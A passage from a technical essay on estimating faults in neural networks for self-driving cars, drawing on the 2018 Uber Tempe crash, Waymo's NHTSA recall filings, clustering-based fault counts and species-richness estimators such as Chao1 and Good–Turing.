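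Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Errors that look harmless in a safety analysis can therefore lead engineers to weaken the system's response to real danger.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the factory braking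 could respond to pedestrians.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked the recordings. Attaoui and colleagues associated this danger with systems that misread gaze, but no system was trying to read the operator's gaze here.

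### Counting the errors, causes and hazards

The number of mispredictions depends on the criterion, even for a single crash. If the data points are a tenth of a second apart, as the times in the data suggest, the system gave about 56 wrong labels in a row. A tester who accepted "bicycle" as a correct label for a woman pushing a bicycle would count about 33. A tester who counted every path prediction that did not put her fully in the car's lane would find about 44 errors. All these errors concerned one person in one encounter and contributed to one hazard, a car that did not brake for someone crossing in front of it.

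In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB explains that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The investigators describe the classifier's outputs but not its inner workings, so a reader can't tell whether the wrong labels came from one fault in a neural network, from several, or from an ordinary rule about crosswalks. The discarded positions, the stationary "other" objects, the one-second delay and the limits on braking were design decisions outside any classifier, and retraining a network would not have changed them.

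After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. In the risk formula, this lowers *h<sub>i</sub>*, the probability that a misprediction leads to harm, but does not change *p<sub>i</sub>*, because wrong labels are as common as before. Counting mispredictions on stored data would therefore not show the improvement.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before that time. This is strong evidence that a better system could have prevented the crash with the same sensors. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result doesn't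 show which change would have been enough.

### Waymo's recalls

Carmakers and operators in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The filings from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, describe failures in a system that operates without anyone behind the wheel. Waymo writes them itself, and they are better at describing what the cars did than at explaining why. The table shows where the error appears to lie, judging by the filings or, for November 2026, by press reports:

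| Recall | Behaviour | Where the error appears to lie |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a towed pickup truck | Prediction |
| December 2025 | Moved off too early near a stopped school bus | Planning |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | Planning |
| June 2026 | Drove into motorway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | Entered closed motorway lanes | Perception and planning |
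| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Not disclosed |

The clearest case of several incidents with one cause is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), where Waymo describes two collisions with the same pickup. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one.

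Waymo attributes both collisions to software that may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The company began to install a correction nine days later and eventually recalled 444 vehicles. The two collisions reveal only one weakness, because they involved the same pickup in the same unusual position. The recall filing doesn't establish whether the misprediction came from a neural network or from a rule that towed vehicles follow directly behind the tow truck, because its field for the defect's cause contains only "NR" ("not reported").

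In the school-bus and flood recalls, the cars had evidently detected something and then responded badly. The cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved on too soon. Waymo links the behaviour to features meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The recall covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests an update introduced the problem. The flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. These cars would have passed a test that only compared the detector's output with a label.

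### One recall, several possible causes

A single recall, like a single cluster, may group failures with different causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 entries into motorway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars in the May events gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. The "and/or" leaves open whether there was one cause or two, and the report's field for the cause is blank.

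Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed how it operates the fleet around planned closures. If the incidents had stopped, nobody could have said which change was responsible, so the remedy doesn't identify the fault either.

Waymo began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, and its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered a closed construction area on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes,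 a phrase that covers both perception and planning.

The two recalls together describe 24 incidents. All of the incidents could come from one weakness that Waymo only partly repaired in June, or the autumn incidents could have a new cause that produces the same visible behavior. The retraining experiments on clusters had a similar problem, because an incomplete repair and a second fault can leave the same errors.

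None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless judged that Waymo's driverless motorway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them, because the cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. The standards use "hazard" in the same way. Waymo also stopped motorway trips nationwide and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

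The other November recall covers the same 4,488 vehicles, but Waymo had corrected that problem before filing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the problem as one of manual traffic control. A car that doesn't stay stopped for an officer may have failed to detect the officer, misclassified the gesture, or classified it correctly and given it too little weight.

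### Incidents without a denominator

Rivers also mentions Waymo's figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't contradict this figure, because it measures how often harm occurs, and a fleet can have a low crash rate even if its software contains many separate weaknesses. Similarly, Windows ran longer between failures as it grew.

Past incidents also don't reliably predict the next one. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all of Uber's test sites. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary car. In another, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in the last, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. None resembled the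 fatal crash. If a crash of that kind had a probability of 1 in 50,000 on each trip, the fleet would have had a 37% chance of completing 50,000 trips without one.

For a weakness that has already caused incidents, field data give the product *p<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>* directly, which no test of the network alone can do. If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres on motorways and enters closed lanes 11 times, the rate is 1.1 per million kilometres, and we can calculate it without knowing how often the network misread a cone.

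An engineer who wants to lower that rate does need to know how often the network misread a closure, because the same 11 incidents could have arisen in two ways. The network might have misread a closure only 11 times, with an incident each time because nothing else in the car caught the error. That would call for a second safeguard. Or it might have misread 11,000 closures, with the map, the other sensors or the traffic ahead preventing an incident in all but one in a thousand. In that case the safeguards already work well, and the network is the obvious thing to repair.

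Companies could use their own driving logs to tell harmful errors from harmless ones, but they rarely publish how many were harmless. In its towed-truck filing, Waymo calls the situation "exceptionally rare" but doesn't say how many similar trucks its cars passed safely. The second-by-second labels from Tempe became public because a woman died and federal investigators asked for the data. For the 37 earlier incidents, the NTSB recorded who hit whom but not how the software had classified the other road users.

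## What this does to estimates of the number of faults

Even complete driving logs would only give an engineer a list of errors. Someone would still have to estimate how many faults caused them, which published studies usually do by counting clusters. Readers can interpret a cluster count in three ways: as the number of faults the test set revealed, the number of faults in the network, or the amount of risk those faults carry.

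A test can reveal far fewer faults than a network has. Network B, the invented example from earlier, has twenty faults, and a test with 1,000 random inputs reveals about eight of them. Neither figure determines the risk, which also depends on how often each fault leads to harm. ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction when it divides driving scenarios into areas such as "known" and "unknown". *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk.

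Papers on DNN testing often use the number of clusters as the number of faults in the network. *CAFD* reports its number of clusters as the total number of faults in each network. *TEASMA*, which predicts what share of a network's faults a test set will detect, counts a fault as detected once the set contains a single input from its cluster. Suppose a network has 150 clusters and a test set contains inputs from a random 30 of them. If every cluster is a separate fault, the detection rate is 20%. If the network has 25 faults with six clusters each, the set has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of missing all six clusters of a given fault, so it detects about 74% of the faults.

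### From 24 faults to 360

The network for reading house numbers (SVHN) that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested had 147 clusters and 213 noise points among its test images. Its fault count depends heavily on how a tester interprets them:

| Assumption about clusters | Assumption about noise points | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Each is one fault | They belong to faults already counted | 147 |
| Each is one fault | Each is a fault of its own | 360 |
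| 6.2 clusters per fault | They belong to faults already counted | about 24 |
| 6.2 clusters per fault | Each is a fault of its own | about 237 |

The ratio of 6.2 is the average redundancy in Attaoui and colleagues' experiment with planted causes. They used pictures of drivers, car seats and roads instead of house numbers, and clustered them with DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN. The range from 24 to 360 is therefore an illustration, not a confidence interval.

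Even within the experiment with planted causes, the number of clusters per cause ranged from 1.6 for the back-seat network to 9.6 for the head-pose network. 147 clusters would correspond to 92 faults at the first ratio and 15 at the second. The ratio for house numbers could be even higher, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues also clustered by label, which tends to separate errors that share a cause but involve different digits.

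There could also be more than 360 faults. One cluster can contain several faults, as often happened with the planted blindspots in SpotCheck, and the 213 noise points include only test images.

How the tester treats noise points can also reverse a comparison between networks. The 12-layer network for small photographs had 187 clusters and 56 noise points. It has more estimated faults than the house-number network if the tester ignores noise points (187 against 147), but fewer if the tester counts each one as a fault (243 against 360).

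### Is the cluster count a minimum?

Discarding noise points and grouping several faults into one cluster can only make a cluster count too low. Aghababaeyan and colleagues treat the count as a guaranteed minimum number of faults, which is correct only if no two clusters share a fault. Neither the experiment with planted causes nor the retraining on single clusters rules out shared faults.

A tester could get a more reliable minimum for the number of faults from a smaller set of clusters. If no two of 20 clusters share a fault, the network has at least 20 faults, whatever the other clusters contain. Checking all 147 house-number clusters against each other would take 10,731 comparisons, but checking 20 would take only 190. The tester could retrain the network on each of the 20 in turn, with a control run, and drop one of any two clusters if retraining on either corrects far more of the other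 than the control run does. Clusters that pass this test could still share a fault if their images look different.

### Estimating faults that no test has revealed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. A test input corresponds to an insect, and the program behaviour it triggers, such as a particular bug, corresponds to a species. Ecologists base their estimates on species they have seen only once or twice, because common species give little evidence of how many they have missed.

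The best-known estimator is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. If testers have seen *S* faults, of which *f*₁ caused exactly one misprediction and *f*₂ exactly two, the estimated total is

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose engineers trace every misprediction from a random test to its cause and find 20 faults. Six caused one misprediction each, three caused two each, and the rest caused more. Chao1 adds 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 unseen faults, for an estimated total of 26.

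The formula is easiest to justify when all faults are equally common. If there are *F* of them and each causes μ mispredictions on average, the expected numbers that cause none, one and two are approximately

$$f_0 = Fe^{-\mu}, \qquad f_1 = F\mu e^{-\mu}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}F\mu^2e^{-\mu}.$$

Dividing *f*₁² by 2*f*₂ cancels μ and leaves *Fe*<sup>−μ</sup>, exactly the number of unseen faults. For network B and 1,000 inputs, the expected number of faults seen is 7.9, with 6.1 seen once and 1.5 seen twice. Chao1 adds 12.1 for the correct total of 20.

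Chao1 underestimates the total on average when some faults are rarer than others. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) therefore describes it as a lower bound. If network B had another thousand faults that each affect one input in 100 million, they would hardly change *f*₁ or *f*₂ in a test of this size, and Chao1 would still give about 20 when the network had 1,020 faults. This is a serious limitation because Adams's data from IBM suggest that very rare faults are common in ordinary software.

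The estimate also varies a lot from one test to the next. In about one in five tests of network B, no fault causes exactly two mispredictions, so the formula divides by zero. In that case, Chiu and Chao replace the added term with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2. With six faults seen once, the estimated number of unseen faults is 15 if no faults were seen twice, 18 if one was, 9 if two were and 6 if three were. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) proposes measuring this sensitivity to sampling alongside the estimate.

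Böhme's main example shows the same instability in a real program. He ran AFL, a fuzzer (a tool that generates test inputs automatically), on an image-processing library for a week and counted the distinct paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. AFL chooses new inputs partly by what earlier ones discovered, so they aren't independent random draws. Böhme also notes that his estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate.

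### Why clustering breaks Chao1

Chao1 depends on the number of faults seen exactly once, *f*₁, and clustering removes these faults. Suppose a tester clusters only the mispredictions from the test set and requires at least two images per cluster. No cluster can have one image, so *f*₁ is zero. Chao1 then adds nothing to the number of faults observed, which implies that the test revealed every fault, however small the test was. This result follows from the minimum cluster size and would be the same for any network.

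Microbiologists have made this mistake with DNA data. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, explain that common processing software discards sequences that appear only once, because it can't distinguish rare microbes from reading errors. Researchers have still applied Chao1 to the remaining sequences, and Deng and colleagues call the results meaningless.

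Counting every noise point as a fault seen once does not solve the problem. For the house-number network, this would make *f*₁ 213. The estimated total would then be about 22,900 faults if no cluster had exactly two images (using the alternative formula), or about 2,600 if ten clusters did (using the usual formula). Many noise points are probably unusual examples of faults that already have a cluster, just as many DNA sequences that appear once are reading errors. Deng and colleagues therefore advise against simply putting such sequences back.

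Chiu and Chao partly solve this problem for DNA data by using the numbers of species that appeared two, three and four times to estimate how many should have appeared once. A simpler version of their formula is approximately 2*f*₂²/(3*f*₃). If 12 faults appeared twice and 8 appeared three times, about 12 should have appeared once. But a clustering algorithm with a minimum of five images per cluster removes all these low counts. Even a minimum of two leaves them unreliable, because one fault split across clusters can add several small ones.

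Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the training and test mispredictions together, so a cluster could contain just one test image. This restores some low counts, but only for faults that also caused errors on training images. The house-number network mispredicted only 151 training images, compared with 3,009 test images.

Capture–recapture, another family of methods, estimates the total number of faults from the overlap between two independent searches. If one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Clusters distort this estimate too, because two teams may find the same fault through different clusters and count it as two. The overlap is then too small and the estimated total too high.

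### Estimating how often unseen faults will matter

Testers can estimate how often unseen faults will cause errors without estimating how many of those faults there are. The simplest method, the Good–Turing estimator, estimates the probability that the next input will reveal a new fault as *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of test inputs. For network B after 1,000 inputs, it gives about 6.1/1,000, or 0.6%, which matches the combined frequency of the faults that remain unseen.

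In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed the same ratio for deciding whether to release software, in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They argue that ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, so developers should estimate the probability that a user encounters an unknown bug. If the test reports come from a random sample of users, they already reflect how people use the program, so developers don't need to model the operational profile separately.

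The "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. The estimate is also zero whenever no bug appears exactly once, even if rare bugs remain.

They add that the ratio automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because a user must get past the first bug to reach the second. This is true only while the software is unchanged. If every simulated run ends in a crash at the same bend, the estimated chance of meeting a new fault is zero, even if the car would crash at the next junction once engineers repaired the first fault. The counts also have to restart after every retraining.

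In 2019, Sundell, Torkar and colleagues, in *Prediction of Undetected Faults in Safety-Critical Software*, derived a formula that needs only the number of tests τ, failures ε and distinct causes υ:

$$\rho = \lambda e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\upsilon^2}{\varepsilon\tau}.$$

In their example, 5,000 random tests produce 46 failures, which engineers trace to 38 faults. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.006, so after engineers remove those faults, 10,000 new random inputs should cause about 60 failures. The Good–Turing estimator gives a similar rate of 0.6% to 0.74%, because between 30 and 37 of the 38 faults must have caused exactly one failure each.

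Despite the paper's title, ρ is the share of the input space that undetected faults occupy, not their number. In the simulation behind the example, 120 faults remained, but fewer larger faults or more smaller ones could occupy the same share. The formula also underestimated the true share by about 10% on average, which is a problem for a safety argument because it makes the system look safer than it is.

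Sundell and colleagues assume that the software has more than 50 faults and that testers run more than 1,000 tests, sampled uniformly from the whole input space. Uniform sampling makes little sense for an image network, since almost every random combination of pixels looks like static. They also found the formula reliable only when the ratio of causes to failures exceeds 0.15. For the house-number network, the ratio of clusters to test mispredictions is about 0.05 (147 to 3,009).

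Using the formula anyway shows how much the result depends on the number of faults. With 26,032 test images, 24 faults would give an undetected share of about 0.0007%, and 360 would give 0.17%. The formula squares the number of faults, so a 15-fold uncertainty in that number becomes a 225-fold uncertainty in the result.

### Applications to neural networks

No published study up to 2026 appears to have used Chao1 or a similar method to estimate the number of undiscovered faults in a neural network. Among the closest applications, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses unseen-species methods to estimate how many theorems language models have learned.

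Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, study operating conditions with too little training data. For activity-recognising wearables such as wristbands, a condition might combine walking, a tilted sensor and vigorous movement. They define the blind-spot mass as the probability that the system encounters a condition with fewer than a chosen number of training examples. When that number is 1, estimating this probability is the Good–Turing problem of unseen species. They also propose a version that weights each condition by its consequences, much like the harm term in the risk formula.

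With a threshold of five examples and finely divided conditions, the estimated blind-spot mass is about 95%. But a network can handle a rare condition correctly, so this doesn't mean the network has many faults or errs on 95% of inputs. The estimate also depends on how finely the conditions are divided. In the same data, adding sensor tilt and intensity of movement to 14 activities produced 78 observed conditions. The 95% figure comes from a still finer division, which left most conditions with very few examples. Fault counts have the same problem when a tester divides one fault into many narrower ones.

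Pal and colleagues calculated these results from the observed frequency of each condition, even though they present the method as Good–Turing estimation. A condition that never appears in the data has an observed frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the total. Their calculation therefore measures how much of the data comes from rare conditions and can't estimate the probability of unseen ones.

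Another useful measurement would be a discovery curve, which shows how many distinct faults testers have found after 100 mispredictions, 200 and so on. A curve that levels off suggests that few common faults remain. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which catalogues recurring failures of language models, identifies this as a missing test. For an image network, engineers would have to trace each misprediction in a random sample to its cause. Drawing the curve from clusters would take much less work, but the curve could level off because errors from new faults merge into existing clusters, or keep rising because old faults split across several.

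A curve for a driving system may never level off. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare triggering events, finding enough of them before release could be too expensive, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

### What a test report should state

A defensible report would start with the misprediction rate, the threshold for counting an output as wrong and the source of the test inputs. The house-number network mispredicted 3,009 of 26,032 test images, or 11.6%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points if the images are a random sample. If testers selected inputs that were likely to be mispredicted, they should state how they corrected for that. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) does this for DeepEST. DeepEST's accuracy estimates were about as precise as those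 of earlier methods, and its samples contained 5 to 30 times as many mispredictions.

The cluster count should come with its settings and the counts from other reasonable settings. "Between 90 and 210 clusters across 12 settings" (an invented example) is more informative than "147 faults". Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings but published only the count from the best-scoring one. *CAFD* later reused their settings for other networks, including one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Similarly, *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* recommends that microbiologists name their processing software, because different programs treat rare sequences differently.

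Engineers should also check a random sample of clusters by hand, looking for other clusters with the same cause. If cluster *i* belongs to a fault with *mᵢ* clusters in total, it counts as 1/*mᵢ* of a fault, and adding these fractions over all clusters gives the number of faults. Suppose engineers check 20 of the 147 house-number clusters. Ten have a cause of their own, and ten share a cause with one other cluster. The average is (10 × 1 + 10 × ½)/20 = 0.75, which suggests about 110 faults instead of 147. This doesn't correct for clusters that contain several faults, so engineers should also note how many of the 20 seem to have more than one cause. They should retrain the network on some of the clusters, with a control run, because images that look alike can be mispredicted for different reasons.

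For each cluster, the report should give the engineers' judgement of the hazard: what the wider system does with the wrong output, how often the condition occurs in use, and which safeguards could prevent harm. A cluster of 300 vans labelled as lorries may need only one line.

The noise points need the same attention. The report should state how many there are, and engineers can look through 213 images in an afternoon. In the earlier example of a network that detects road users, a missed pedestrian in dark clothes appeared about once in 10,000 frames. A single misprediction of that kind can't form a cluster, so a report that discards noise points would leave out the fault that accounts for 93% of the risk.
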